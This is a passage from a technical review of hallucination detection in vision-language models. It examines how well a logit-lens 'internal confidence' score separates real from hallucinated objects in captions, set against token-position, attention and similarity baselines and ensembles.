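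The two original models' scores vary across the three tests, but InstructBLIP-7B always scores higher than LLaVA-1.5-7B, by 15, 9.5 and 8 points. Lai and colleagues suggest that InstructBLIP's Q-Former filters out erroneous visual features because its pretraining aligned images with text. InstructBLIP also has only 32 image tokens, which gives a hallucinated object fewer chances to score high by accident. But the Q-Former can't be the whole explanation, because InstructBLIP-13B has one too and its 72.34% is no better than LLaVA's.

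### Comparing AUPRC values

The AUPRC values for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO look much further apart than the AUROC values. Chen and colleagues report an AUPRC of 57.5% and Lai and colleagues report 91.21%, even though Chen and colleagues report the higher AUROC. The AUPRC values differ this much because Lai and colleagues, unlike Chen and colleagues, treat real objects as the positive class.

With the two bell curves from before, the precision at any threshold is

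$$P = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi) F}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of positives, $H$ the share of positives that the detector picks out, and $F$ the share of negatives that it picks out by mistake. Averaging $P$ over all values of $H$ from 0 to 1 gives the AUPRC. For an AUROC of 78.6% and a hallucinated share of 25.1%, as Chen and colleagues found, the result is about 57%. If real objects are the positives instead, $\pi$ becomes 74.9% and the result is about 91%. A single detector can therefore have both of the published values.

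Treating real objects as positive makes weak detectors look strong when hallucinations are rare. Lai and colleagues report an AUPRC of 92.03% on Qwen3-VL-8B, higher than on LLaVA. Only 10.66% of the objects in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions were hallucinated, so a random ranking would score about 89%. Chen and colleagues report an AUPRC of 38.2% for the same model, where chance is 20.8%. Their lowest COCO values are 25.6% for Gemma-4-E4B and 22.2% for InternVL3.5-8B, where chance is about 15%.

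The two groups' figures for the share of hallucinated objects in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions also differ by a factor of two. Lai and colleagues count every object token in the captions, while Chen and colleagues count an object only once per caption. Counting repeats probably lowers the share, as with LLaVA's captions, and Qwen3-VL writes long captions, so this may explain much of the difference. Even two AUPRC values with the same positive class may therefore have different chance levels.

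The mAP values from the original test fit neither set. Nick Jiang and colleagues treat real objects as positive, as Lai and colleagues do, so their values should be around 0.9. In their removal experiment, which also used 5,000 COCO training images, 77.5% of the distinct objects in LLaVA's captions were real. With that share and an AUROC of 0.68, the bell-curve calculation gives an AUPRC of about 0.87. Jiang and colleagues report 0.60, which is lower than a random ranking would get.

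The most likely explanation is that the detection test used a more even mix of real and hallucinated objects. With equal numbers of each, the calculation gives 0.67 for LLaVA and 0.83 for InstructBLIP, not far above the reported 0.60 and 0.78. The baseline results also suggest a more even mix, because a detector with an AUROC of 0.47 should have an AUPRC close to the share of positives, and the baseline's mAP (mean average precision) was 0.49. The reported scores may also be means of average precision calculated separately for each object category, as the "m" in mAP often implies. The paper does not give the share of real objects in this test or define mAP.

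Even within that paper, mAP values are not comparable between models. InstructBLIP and Cambrian-1 both have an AUROC of 0.83, but their mAP values are 0.78 and 0.97. LLaVA-NeXT has an mAP of 0.95 with an AUROC of only 0.75. The baseline already had an mAP of 0.93 or more for the two newer models, Cambrian-1 and LLaVA-NeXT, so real objects must have made up a large majority in their tests.

### Errors in the CHAIR labels

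All the captioning results depend on CHAIR's labels. Chen and colleagues describe several kinds of error, and the errors do not all affect internal confidence in the same direction.

One kind of labelling error makes the detector look worse than it is. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B often use "orange" as a colour, which CHAIR then labels as a hallucinated fruit. The colour and the fruit share a vocabulary entry, so the image tokens of an orange car may well decode to "orange" with a high probability. Accepting the word would then be correct, but it would be scored as a missed hallucination. The same could happen if a caption quotes a shirt printed with "cat in the house" and the image tokens over the lettering decode to "cat".

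Hypothetical objects can make internal confidence look more accurate than it is. Chen and colleagues give the example of a caption that describes an empty park as a great place for people to enjoy a sunny afternoon. CHAIR labels "people" as hallucinated, although the caption does not claim that anyone is there. Internal confidence would probably be low for "people", so the detector would get credit for catching an error the model never made.

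CHAIR also misses invented second instances of a real object, like the second dog by the door, so these errors do not count against internal confidence.

A simple formula shows how much wrong labels can matter. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the objects labelled as hallucinated are in fact real, and their scores are like those of other real objects. The detector ranks these no better than chance against the rest of the real objects, so the measured AUROC is

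$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,A + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, a detector with a true AUROC of 90% would measure 86%, and even a perfect one would measure only 95%.

Chen and colleagues tried to remove words that do not refer to objects. They dropped "orange" from their main results, but putting it back did not change their conclusions. They also gave the captions and the lists of matched words to the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, and asked whether each word referred to an object in the image. This filter would exclude the phone in "phone number" and the hypothetical people in the park. It removed 10–15% of the objects for Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL2-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, but the detectors' relative performance stayed the same.

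This makes it unlikely that such words determine which detector scores higher. It is weaker evidence about the AUROC values, because Claude did not see the images and so could not notice an object that the annotators had overlooked or an invented second instance of a real object.

Overlooked objects may be a bigger problem on Objects365. That dataset has outlined objects but no human captions, so CHAIR counts a correct mention of an object that nobody outlined as hallucinated. The hallucinated share for LLaVA-1.5-7B rises from 25.1% on COCO to 39.2% on Objects365. If the whole increase came from real objects mislabeled as hallucinated, $\varepsilon$ would be 36%, and the formula would lower the COCO result of 78.6% to 68%, compared with the 67.0% measured on Objects365.

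This agreement does not hold for other models. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the hallucinated share more than doubles, from 20.8% on COCO to 43.7% on Objects365, and the formula predicts that AUROC will fall from 69.1% to 59%. The measured AUROC is 68.8%, almost the same as on COCO, so missing annotations cannot account for all the extra hallucinations. Some of the lower accuracy on Objects365 may come from its 365 categories, many of which have names that image tokens are less likely to decode to.

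### Questions instead of captions

On POPE's yes/no questions, internal confidence does little better than guessing. Lai and colleagues report AUROC values from 46.39% to 63.74%, with an average of 54.4% over five models. This is surprising at first, because present objects generally score higher than absent ones, and POPE tests whether a model can tell if an object is present.

The meaning of the result depends on which token the detector scores and what counts as a positive case. Lai and colleagues state in their appendix that they count a response containing "Yes" as real and any other response as hallucinated, and that the ground truth comes from COCO's annotations. They do not specify whether the detectors score the answer or the object's name in the question, but they describe POPE as a test "beyond object words", which suggests that the detectors score the answer.

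If the detector scores "yes" or "no", we would expect a result near chance. Internal confidence would then be the highest probability that any image token decodes to "yes", and there is no reason to expect a patch showing a dog or grass to decode to that word.

Scoring the object's name might not help either. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the AUPRC is 85.87% but the AUROC is only 54.41%, so about 85% of the cases must be positive. POPE asks about present and absent objects equally often, so the positives cannot be just the present objects. They are more likely to be the questions the model answered correctly. But when a model correctly answers "no" about an absent dog, the internal confidence of "dog" should be low, so the detector would call the correct answer a hallucination. These failures on absent objects would largely cancel out the detector's successes on present ones.

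The POPE figures are therefore poor evidence about whether internal confidence indicates that an object is in the picture. A direct test would compare the score of the object in each question with COCO's annotations. Nick Jiang and colleagues came close to this by scoring all 80 categories on 5,000 images, but they only plotted the score distributions for present and absent objects and didn't report an AUROC.

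CLEVR is further from the score's original purpose because its questions are about colours, materials, counts and comparisons. The AUROC is between 41.72% and 56.11%. If the model wrongly says that the small cube is red, a red sphere elsewhere in the scene can still give "red" a high internal confidence. A count such as "three" is not a property of any one patch, so no image token needs to decode to it. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B has an AUPRC of 99.40% despite an AUROC of 51.79%, which suggests that it answered nearly all the questions correctly.

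## Whether the score follows the image or the text

Hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption, so a detector can do well on caption benchmarks without using the image. The token position baseline does this, and on COCO it usually has a higher AUROC than internal confidence. Chen and colleagues ran six experiments to find out how much seven detectors depend on the image and how much on the text.

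Two of the detectors use only the model's output. They are the probability of the object's word and entropy, which is high when the model divides its probability among many possible words. The other five use the model's hidden vectors or its attention weights, which set how much information one position takes from another. They are internal confidence, two similarity scores and two attention scores. The similarity scores, Contextual Lens and GLSim, compare the caption word's hidden vector with those of the image tokens. The attention scores add up the attention from the caption word to the image tokens (SVAR) or to the earlier words of the caption (PAS).

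The experiments cover only objects in captions, using open models with at most 13 billion parameters. Larger models may hallucinate differently, and position cannot matter in a one-word answer to a question. The most detailed results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B. Chen and colleagues found similar trends on Objects365 and with randomly sampled captions.

### Token position as a detector

The baseline gives an object $o$ one of two scores:

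$$s(o) = t_o \qquad \text{or} \qquad s(o) = \frac{t_o}{T}$$

Here $t_o$ is the position of the object's first token in the caption and $T$ is the caption's length in tokens. An object with a high score is treated as a likely hallucination. If the word "bench" first appears at token 90 of 100, it scores 90 or 0.9, whether or not the image contains a bench.

On COCO, $t_o$ has an average AUROC of 79.7% over six models, compared with 76.2% for internal confidence and 79.5% and 73.2% for the similarity scores GLSim and Contextual Lens. It is within two points of the attention scores. Dividing $t_o$ by the caption's length raises the average to 80.5% and gives a higher AUROC than any of the seven detectors on both LLaVA models.

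The table shows how many points internal confidence is ahead of $t_o$, with a minus sign where it is behind.

| Model | COCO, AUROC | COCO, AUPRC | Objects365, AUROC | Objects365, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −4.8 | +2.8 | −5.9 | −1.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | −8.4 | −0.5 | −7.9 | −5.1 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | −0.4 | +6.8 | −2.9 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −4.8 | +1.0 | +12.0 | +13.1 |
| InternVL2-8B | +0.1 | +6.5 | +7.0 | +10.6 |
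| Gemma-4-E4B | −2.4 | −1.6 | +2.8 | +3.2 |
| Average | −3.5 | +2.6 | +0.9 | +4.1 |

Internal confidence does better than position on AUPRC, which depends heavily on the objects a detector ranks as most suspect. Its lowest-scoring objects therefore seem to be hallucinations more often than the last objects in a caption, even though position ranks objects better overall. Internal confidence loses this advantage on COCO when position is divided by caption length, which raises position's average AUPRC to 49.0%, against 48.1% for internal confidence.

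On Objects365, internal confidence does better than position on both averages, mainly because of Qwen3-VL and InternVL2. Hallucinated objects appear late less consistently in these two models' captions of Objects365 images. Internal confidence does not always do better on newer models, however. On COCO, its AUROC is 4 points lower than position's on Qwen3.5-9B and 13.5 points lower on InternVL3.5-8B.

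Hallucinations come late for two likely reasons. A model may infer further objects from the ones it has already named, such as a fork from a table and plates. It may also describe large, obvious objects first and leave small ones, which are harder to recognise, until later. If so, the order of the objects carries some information about the picture, because the model used the picture to decide what to mention first.

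*NoLan* (2026) offers some support for the first reason. It compares a model's next-word probabilities with and without the image. The two become more alike as the text goes on, though not at every step, so later words seem to depend less on the image. The comparison does not show whether those words are wrong, so it helps explain the position effect but does not measure it.

### Removing and replacing earlier sentences

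On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the similarity and attention scores all correlate with token position at 0.70 or higher, compared with at most 0.43 for internal confidence and the output-based scores. Any accurate detector would rate objects mentioned later as more suspect on average, so a correlation alone does not show that a detector uses position.

Chen and colleagues therefore changed the objects' positions directly. They took objects from the fifth sentence onwards, deleted the sentences before each object and recomputed the scores. Because deletion also removes the content of those sentences, they ran a second version that replaced each earlier sentence with one of similar length that fits almost any picture, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." This removes the content but keeps the object at about the same position. If deletion lowers a hallucination score by 1.00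 and replacement lowers it by 0.07, position accounts for 93% of the drop caused by deletion.

By this measure, position accounted for about 98% of the drop for PAS, 93% for SVAR, 67% for GLSim and 20% for Contextual Lens. These detectors scored the same object in the same picture as less likely to be hallucinated when it was mentioned earlier. The effect was smaller on Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4. The output-based scores tended to show the opposite effect, probably because a word is harder to predict without the text before it.

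No such edit changes internal confidence, but this does not show that the score depends on the image. A fixed list that gave "person" 0.9 and "fork" 0.2 for every image would not change either.

*HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) shows how an object's position in the caption can mislead a detector that uses attention. In LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of 5,000 COCO images, real objects draw more attention to the image than hallucinated ones on average, but at most individual positions the hallucinated objects draw as much or more.

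Hallucinated objects can have more attention than real ones at each position in the caption but less on average, which is an instance of Simpson's paradox. Suppose, with invented numbers, that real objects have an attention of 0.30 early in the caption and 0.10 late, and hallucinated objects have 0.32 and 0.12. If 80% of the real objects come early and 80% of the hallucinated ones come late, the average is 0.26 for real objects and 0.16 for hallucinated ones.

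Repetition has a similar effect, because first mentions draw more attention than later ones and captions repeat real objects more often than hallucinated ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared. Internal confidence gives a word the same score at every mention, so it avoids both problems.

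### Replacing the image with a grey one

To test whether the detectors use the image, Chen and colleagues replaced each image with a plain grey one. They kept the original captions and labels, then recomputed the scores. A detector that depends on the image should then perform at chance, which is an AUPRC of 22.8% for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

Internal confidence had an AUPRC of 50.4% on LLaVA-1.5-13B with the real images. It fell to chance or below with the grey image, and to about chance on the other models. The output-based scores also fell to about chance, while the similarity scores mostly ended slightly above it. SVAR and PAS barely changed on the two LLaVA models and InstructBLIP. They depended more on the image in some newer models. SVAR fell on Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, and PAS fell on InternVL2.

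SVAR's result is surprising because the score sums attention to image tokens. But this attention falls as the caption goes on, apparently even when the image is blank, so the sum can reflect a word's position rather than what is in the picture.

The grey image also shows that the accuracy of internal confidence on real photographs comes from what the image tokens represent. A fixed list of likely and unlikely words would separate real objects from hallucinated ones equally well without the picture, but internal confidence does not.

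Internal confidence depends on the image, but it is often less accurate than a rule that uses only an object's position in the caption. Internal confidence fails when the logit lens gives a misleading reading of the image tokens, while the position rule fails when a real object comes late or a hallucinated one comes early. In ordinary COCO captions, the position rule's errors lower the AUROC less on most models.

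Some evidence of hallucination may also lie outside the image tokens. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict hallucinations from hidden vectors before the model had written anything. They tried features from the vision encoder, image tokens inside the language model, and tokens of the user's query, which already carried information from the image. Late-layer vectors of the query tokens worked best for most of the eight models, and the best classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.93.

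Internal confidence cannot use the vectors of query tokens. The comparison is indirect, because the classifiers needed training and covered tasks other than captioning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was among the exceptions, as features from its vision encoder alone worked best, with an AUROC of about 0.79.

### Hallucinations that persist without the image

Some hallucinations come from language patterns and others from errors in how the model represents the image. Chen and colleagues separated them by running each caption through the model again with a grey image. They classed a hallucination as language-based if the model's most likely next token at the hallucinated object stayed the same, and as image-sensitive if it changed. A fork after "a plate of food with broccoli and a" could be a language-based case.

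For language-based hallucinations on LLaVA-1.5-13B, all five internal scores had a higher AUPRC than the output-based scores, by 12 to 24 points. For image-sensitive hallucinations on the same model, the output-based scores matched the best internal score and beat some of the others by up to 11 points. On Qwen3-VL and InternVL2, they beat all five internal scores.

The way the hallucinations were split probably explains part of this result. A hallucination counts as language-based when the preceding text alone makes its word the most likely one. The model will then often give the word a high probability with the real image too, so a detector based on output probability will miss the hallucination. The split therefore groups together the cases that are hardest for output-based scores.

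The image-sensitive group is also mixed. A grey image is an unusual input and can change the model's prediction for reasons unrelated to misreading the original picture. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a cleaner split would widen the difference between the groups.

The original reason for looking in the image tokens was that they may hold little trace of an object that came from the text. The result for language-based hallucinations is consistent with that.

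### When the image tokens are wrong

Internal confidence can show that a caption departs from the image tokens, but not that the image tokens themselves are wrong, because the caption and the score both depend on them. If the vision encoder represents a papaya as an apple, the language model may write "apple", and a search of the image tokens for "apple" will find it.

*EAZY* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that was given an image of a fruit stand with bananas and kiwis and mentioned apples and oranges that were not there. Three image tokens on the lower part of a papaya decoded to "apple" and "orange" under the logit lens. When the researchers replaced these tokens with zeros, the caption no longer mentioned apples or oranges, and it now included the kiwis. Internal confidence would probably have accepted both hallucinated fruits.

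They then tested internal confidence on 200 COCO images chosen because they consistently cause hallucinations, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and human labels. The detector classified 62.56% of the objects correctly and accepted 81.6% of the real ones. Of the objects it accepted, 61.93% were real, and of those it flagged, 64.16% were hallucinated. These figures imply that about 55% of the objects were real and that the detector caught only about 40% of the hallucinated ones.

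A different threshold would catch more hallucinations but also flag more real objects. The images were unusually difficult, so the miss rate should be lower on ordinary photographs. It is unclear how many of the misses came from misread image tokens. In the same images, replacing the five image tokens that received the most attention from a hallucinated word removed 74.17% of the hallucinated objects. This suggests that most of the hallucinations depended on a few places in the picture.

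However, some of these tokens may not decode to the hallucinated word. Che and colleagues note that the logit lens does not find all the tokens responsible. When the responsible tokens don't decode to the word, internal confidence could still be low, and the detector could catch the error even though the hallucination came from the image.

Scoring the caption with a second model's image tokens might catch misread images, because the second model may not make the same mistake. Chen and colleagues tried only the two similarity scores as detectors on captions from other models.

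### Asking for small objects first

If position predicts hallucinations because models usually mention obvious objects first, changing the order should make position a weaker predictor. Chen and colleagues asked for the least obvious, smallest or hardest-to-see elements first and the most prominent objects afterwards. A visually impaired user might ask for this order to learn about things that are easy to miss.

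Hallucinations then came much earlier in the captions. To separate the effect of position from the effect of mentioning different objects, Chen and colleagues compared only objects that appeared in both an image's original and new captions. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS fell to near chance, and token position did no better than the output-based scores. Internal confidence and the similarity scores now did better than the attention scores.

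The position-dependent scores also lost much of their advantage on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP, but less on Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4. The attention scores depend less on position in some of these newer models, and the prompt changes the order of objects more in some of them than in others.

For internal confidence on LLaVA, the result follows almost entirely from the method. The image tokens do not depend on the prompt, so a word has the same score under both prompts. Restricting the test to shared objects also keeps the labels the same. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on position, but it provides little evidence about how well internal confidence would handle the new objects that such a prompt adds to the caption, which may be smaller and harder to decode.

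### Text and the image tokens of InstructBLIP and InternVL2

Internal confidence correlates more closely with the other internal scores in InstructBLIP and InternVL2 than in the other four models. Chen and colleagues suggest that in both models, language shapes the image tokens before they reach the language model. This is true of InstructBLIP but does not match the published design of InternVL2.

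Dai and colleagues found that the text given to InstructBLIP's Q-Former, the user's instruction, makes a real difference to the image tokens. In a version with a different language model, leaving it out lowered the average result on datasets used in training from 94.1 to 89.8.

The instruction in the captioning experiments was the same for every picture and named no objects. The Q-Former never receives the caption, so the image tokens cannot contain information about which objects the model will later hallucinate. With a grey image, internal confidence drops to about chance at separating real objects from hallucinated ones, so the instruction alone does not account for the separation.

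With a question such as "Is there a dog in this image?", the word "dog" would enter the Q-Former and might make an image token decode to "dog" even when the image contains no dog. The captioning experiments cannot rule this out.

The correlations may be higher in InstructBLIP simply because all five internal scores are accurate there. Each has an AUROC between 86% and 89%, and detectors this accurate tend to agree with one another.

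Chen and colleagues say that InternVL2 passes the image through a pretrained language model before the main language model. *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024), by the model's developers, Chen, Wang and colleagues, instead describes a small network that maps image features to image tokens, as in LLaVA-1.5. *How Far Are We to GPT-4V?* (2024) describes the same design for the preceding version, InternVL 1.5. The mix-up may come from the original *InternVL* (2023), which had a language-model component called QLLaMA with learned queries.

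No text therefore enters InternVL2's image tokens when someone uses the model, so something else must explain its higher correlations. The reason may be that its developers connected the vision encoder to a language model and trained it to help predict text. This could make the encoder's features easier to decode into words, but it would not give internal confidence any information about the caption.

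### Combining detectors

If internal confidence and position make different errors, a detector that uses both should do better than either. Chen and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, which adds up the scores with learned weights and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{hallucinated}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_j w_j s_j)}}$$

Here $s_j$ is the score from detector $j$, $w_j$ its weight and $b$ a constant. They learned the weights on 5,000 COCO training images and tested the result on 5,000 validation images. Starting with token position alone, they added the detectors in groups, beginning with those that depend most on position. The results for LLaVA-1.5-13B were:

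| Detectors in the ensemble | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Token position | 0.51 |
| + SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| + Contextual Lens and GLSim | 0.61 |
| + internal confidence | 0.66 |
| + output probability and entropy | 0.71 |

On its own, internal confidence has an AUPRC of 0.50 on this model, slightly below token position. It still adds 0.05 to an ensemble that already reaches 0.61, so it must detect some hallucinations that the other scores miss. SVAR and PAS have higher AUROCs than internal confidence, but adding them to token position gains only 0.02.

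Each gain depends on the order in which the detectors are added to the ensemble. GLSim already uses the logit lens to choose which image tokens to compare with the caption word, so it probably contains some of the same information as internal confidence. Adding internal confidence directly to token position might therefore give a larger gain than 0.05.

*EnsemHalDet* (Miyazato, Kitada and Harada, 2026) reports a similar benefit for questions about images. Across several datasets, combining detectors built on different internal signals worked better than any single detector.

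Zohrabi and colleagues combine position with internal signals in a different way. They train one classifier on data in which real and hallucinated objects are equally common at each position, so that it cannot use position as a shortcut. A separate model estimates how often objects at a given position are real. If the two give probabilities $f$ and $g$ that an object is real, the combined probability is

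$$p = \frac{fg}{fg + (1-f)(1-g)}$$

Suppose the internal signals give an object a 30% probability of being real. If 95% of objects at that position in the caption are real, the combined probability is 89%. If only 60% are real, it is 39%. An object with the same internal evidence can therefore be accepted early in a caption and flagged later. Zohrabi and colleagues use attention and output confidence as the internal signals, but one could add internal confidence.

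Unlike internal confidence alone, both approaches need labelled captions for training. They also rely on position having the same effect as it did in the training data. For captions that begin with small objects, the learned weights or the estimate $g$ would probably need to change.

Chen and colleagues found that adding internal confidence to the ensemble clearly helped on both LLaVA models, but helped little on Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B once the ensemble included the similarity and attention scores. The output-based scores also added little on these two newer models.

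## Small, hidden and look-alike objects

Internal confidence can be too low for a real object or too high for an absent one. A real object gets a low score when no image token decodes strongly to its word. The object may cover too few tokens, something in front of it may take most of the probability, or the tokens may decode to another word for the same thing. An absent object gets a high score if even one token decodes strongly to its word, which can happen when part of the picture resembles that object.

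There is much more evidence on words and resemblance than on size and occlusion. *GLSim* (Park and Li, 2025) and *VisER* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compare internal confidence with their own detectors, but neither reports the accuracy of internal confidence by object size or by how much of an object is visible. Nick Jiang and colleagues and Lai and colleagues don't report this either. The claims below about small and hidden objects are therefore inferences from how the score works.

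### Small objects

COCO calls an object small if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks a photograph that is 640 pixels wide to 336 pixels, so a square object of that size shrinks too:

$$32 \times \frac{336}{640} = 16.8 \text{ pixels}, \qquad \frac{16.8^2}{14^2} = 1.44 \text{ patches}$$

The object covers an area equal to 0.25% of the 576 patches. It is 1.2 patches wide and rarely lines up with the grid, so it usually straddles two columns and two rows. In the worst position, it spreads evenly over four patches and fills only 36% of each. Averaged over all positions, the object fills 71% of the patch that contains the most of it, and the rest of that patch is background. The object completely fills a patch in only 4% of positions.

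The maximum does not penalise the object for its small area, but a small object has fewer tokens that could be readable. For fairly large objects, Neo and colleagues found the correct class as the top word in 23.7% of patches. If every patch had this chance independently, the probability that at least one of $m$ patches succeeds would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.237)^m$$

This gives 66% for four patches and more than 99.9% for thirty. The chance per patch is probably lower for a small object, since its patches also contain background. But a word can pass a 10% threshold without being the top word, and neighbouring tokens often hold some information about the object.

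A small spoon that is in the image depends on about four of the 576 image tokens for a match, while a hallucinated spoon can get a false match from any of them.

Scores based on attention can have the opposite problem. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) describes how a word's attention spreads over many image tokens when the object is large or appears several times, which can look like uncertainty even if the model has recognised the object clearly. The method therefore groups the tokens into segments of the picture before measuring the spread. Internal confidence doesn't need this correction because it is a maximum over the image tokens.

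Small objects may be less of a problem in ordinary captions than the arithmetic suggests. The detector only judges objects that the model mentions, and a model that barely registers a small object will often leave it out. This helps less when the prompt asks for the smallest objects first, as Chen and colleagues' prompt did.

COCO's object outlines would make the effect of size easy to measure. One could group the real objects in the captions by area and compute an AUROC for each group, using the same hallucinated objects each time, since those have no size.

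### Higher resolution

LLaVA-NeXT can divide a larger picture into four tiles of 336 by 336 pixels and encode each separately, along with a shrunken copy of the whole picture. The small object is then about 34 pixels wide in the tiles and covers an area equal to 5.8 patches. It always fills at least one patch completely, so at least one token comes from a patch with no background.

The number of image tokens also rises, to as many as 2,880, and the object still accounts for only 0.25% of them, counting the shrunken copy. Higher resolution therefore adds chances of correct and false readings in about the same proportion. It helps mainly because the patches are cleaner and the encoder has more detail. The extra chances of a false match are a reason to raise the threshold. Nick Jiang and colleagues used a threshold of 40% for LLaVA-NeXT and 10% for LLaVA-1.5, but they don't explain the difference.

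Internal confidence is more accurate on LLaVA-NeXT than on LLaVA-1.5-7B in two tests on COCO. The AUROC rises from 72.9% to 77.8% in Park and Li's test, and from 73.9% to 78.0% in a smaller, 500-image test by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues. The two models differ in training as well as resolution, so the gain may not come from LLaVA-NeXT's higher resolution.

A larger input is not enough. Qwen2.5-VL keeps a photograph close to its original size, but internal confidence reaches an AUROC of only 60.3% in the first of these tests and 64.8% in the second, possibly because the model merges each block of 2 by 2 patches into one token, which covers 28 by 28 pixels. An object of 32 by 32 pixels then has the area of 1.3 tokens, slightly less than in LLaVA-1.5, even though the encoder receives it in more detail.

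The logit lens also works less well on this model. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* shows maps from Qwen2.5-VL that only partly match the target object. The paper attributes this to the training loss, which covers only text and so does not keep an image token tied to its own patch. The model could then recognise an object and mention it in the caption without any image token decoding to the object's name.

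The results on InstructBLIP are another reason to doubt that resolution explains most of the differences between models. Its encoder takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, in which the small object is 11 pixels wide and covers less area than one patch. Yet internal confidence has some of its highest AUROC values on InstructBLIP. This may be because the model mentions fewer small objects, but nobody has checked.

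### Partly hidden objects

When one object partly covers another, their words compete within the same distributions. One can see this by rewriting the softmax for the word $o$ of the hidden object, with $z_u$ as the logit of each vocabulary token $u$:

$$p_o = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{u \neq o} e^{\,z_u - z_o}}$$

The probability of $o$ depends only on the differences between its logit and the others. Suppose a patch shows a car behind a tree, and the logits are 5 for "tree", 4 for "leaf" and 3 for "car". If the vocabulary had only these three words, "car" would have a probability of 9%. If removing the tree lowered the logits of "tree" and "leaf" to 1, the probability of "car" would rise to 79%, although its own logit had not changed. A detector with a threshold of 10% would therefore flag "car" as a hallucination when the tree is there and accept it when the tree is gone.

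How much this matters depends on which parts of the object are visible. A car whose front half sticks out from behind a wall still has many patches that show only the car, and the maximum can come from the clearest of them. A bicycle behind railings may have just as much visible area, but every patch also contains some railing. The visible parts can also have their own names. If only an arm shows at the edge of a doorway, its tokens may decode to "hand" or "sleeve" and give little probability to "person".

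An object's surroundings can partly make up for this. The token for a headlight may contain information about the rest of the car, from the vision encoder and from earlier image tokens inside the language model. Because the tokens are ordered row by row from the top of the picture, those near the bottom have more context available than those near the top.

But context can also raise the probability of an object that fits the scene but isn't in it. Internal confidence cannot distinguish a probability for "car" that comes from visible parts of a car from one that comes from the surrounding road.

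### Different words for the same object

Nick Jiang and colleagues tested how well individual patches decode to the names of COCO's categories. They used COCO's outlines to find each patch's category, then checked whether the category's name was among the logit lens's top 3, 5 or 10 words for that patch. The table gives some of the results.

| Category | Patches | Name in top 3 | Name in top 10 |
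|---|---|---|---|
| toilet | 1,131 | 92.0% | 99.6% |
| stop sign | 237 | 85.7% | 89.9% |
| banana | 101 | 77.2% | 83.2% |
| cell phone | 64 | 73.4% | 82.8% |
| cat | 2,239 | 57.7% | 66.5% |
| couch | 2,435 | 33.4% | 63.2% |
| dining table | 7,403 | 25.4% | 74.9% |
| knife | 50 | 24.0% | 34.0% |
| cup | 181 | 9.4% | 30.4% |
| sports ball | 45 | 4.4% | 20.0% |
| person | 11,528 | 0.5% | 12.6% |
| all 80 categories | 55,988 | 32.7% | 52.2% |

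People account for a fifth of all the patches, and without them the overall share in the top 3 would be 41%. Nick Jiang and colleagues suggest that tokens showing people decode to more specific words, such as "doctor", "skier" or "girl", whereas the usual word for a banana or a toothbrush is its category name. They do not test this hypothesis.

The paper's scores for whole captions fit the hypothesis. "Man" scores 96.33% at the anniversary party and "woman" scores 83.76% in a kitchen, but "person" scores at most 2.10% in the four pictures for which the paper gives its score. The comparison is only suggestive, because the people in those four pictures may be hallucinated or very small.

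The table also suggests that size is not the main reason some categories decode badly. Bananas and phones are much smaller than couches, but their patches decode to the right name more than twice as often. The results for rare categories are uncertain, however. The 64 phone patches may come from a few close-ups, and five categories have fewer than ten patches each, including "tennis racket" (88.9% on nine patches) and "baseball bat" (0% on three).

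Some object names are unusual. Few people would call a tennis ball a "sports ball", so a token that shows one is more likely to decode to "tennis" or "ball". "Dining table" is often just outside the top 3, perhaps because words for the food and dishes on the table rank higher.

Internal confidence can be high even when patch accuracy is low, because one good patch is enough. If a person covers 100 patches and each independently has a 0.5% chance of ranking "person" in its top 3, there is a 39% chance that at least one does. The true chance is probably lower, because patches that show the same person tend to decode to similar words. For a cat, at 57.7% per patch, a handful of patches would almost always include at least one with "cat" in its top 3.

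A word's rank also limits its probability. If ten words rank above "person", each is at least as probable, so "person" can have a probability of at most 1/11, or 9.1%. Nick Jiang and colleagues do not explain how they combined the layers to get their ranking. If each ranking comes from a single layer, "person" was below LLaVA's 10% threshold at that layer in at least 87% of the patches that show people.

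Differences between categories lower the AUROC even if the score works well within each category, because a real person with a score of 1% counts as an error against a hallucinated fork with 5%. Suppose that a fifth of the real objects are people, that their scores are no better than chance, and that the AUROC for the other real objects is 85%. The overall AUROC is then

$$0.2 \times 50\% + 0.8 \times 85\% = 78\%$$

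Looking up the caption's own word avoids part of this problem. If the caption mentions a man, "man" is probably closer than "person" to what the tokens decode to. Using the caption's word helps less when that word is general, as in "several people", and the tokens decode to something specific.

Lai and colleagues mention synonyms as a limitation of their own score for instruction tokens. Their lists of decoded words show that many versions of a word can compete. In LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, the top words for one instruction token include "image", "Image", "images" and the Chinese word for "picture". For a photograph of a baseball player in a white uniform, the decoded words also include the Chinese for "white clothes".

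Image tokens are decoded into the same vocabulary, so capitalised and Chinese versions of a word could take probability from it, just as plurals and synonyms do. This may be partly why internal confidence does worse on some newer models with multilingual vocabularies, but nobody has measured how much probability goes to words in other languages.

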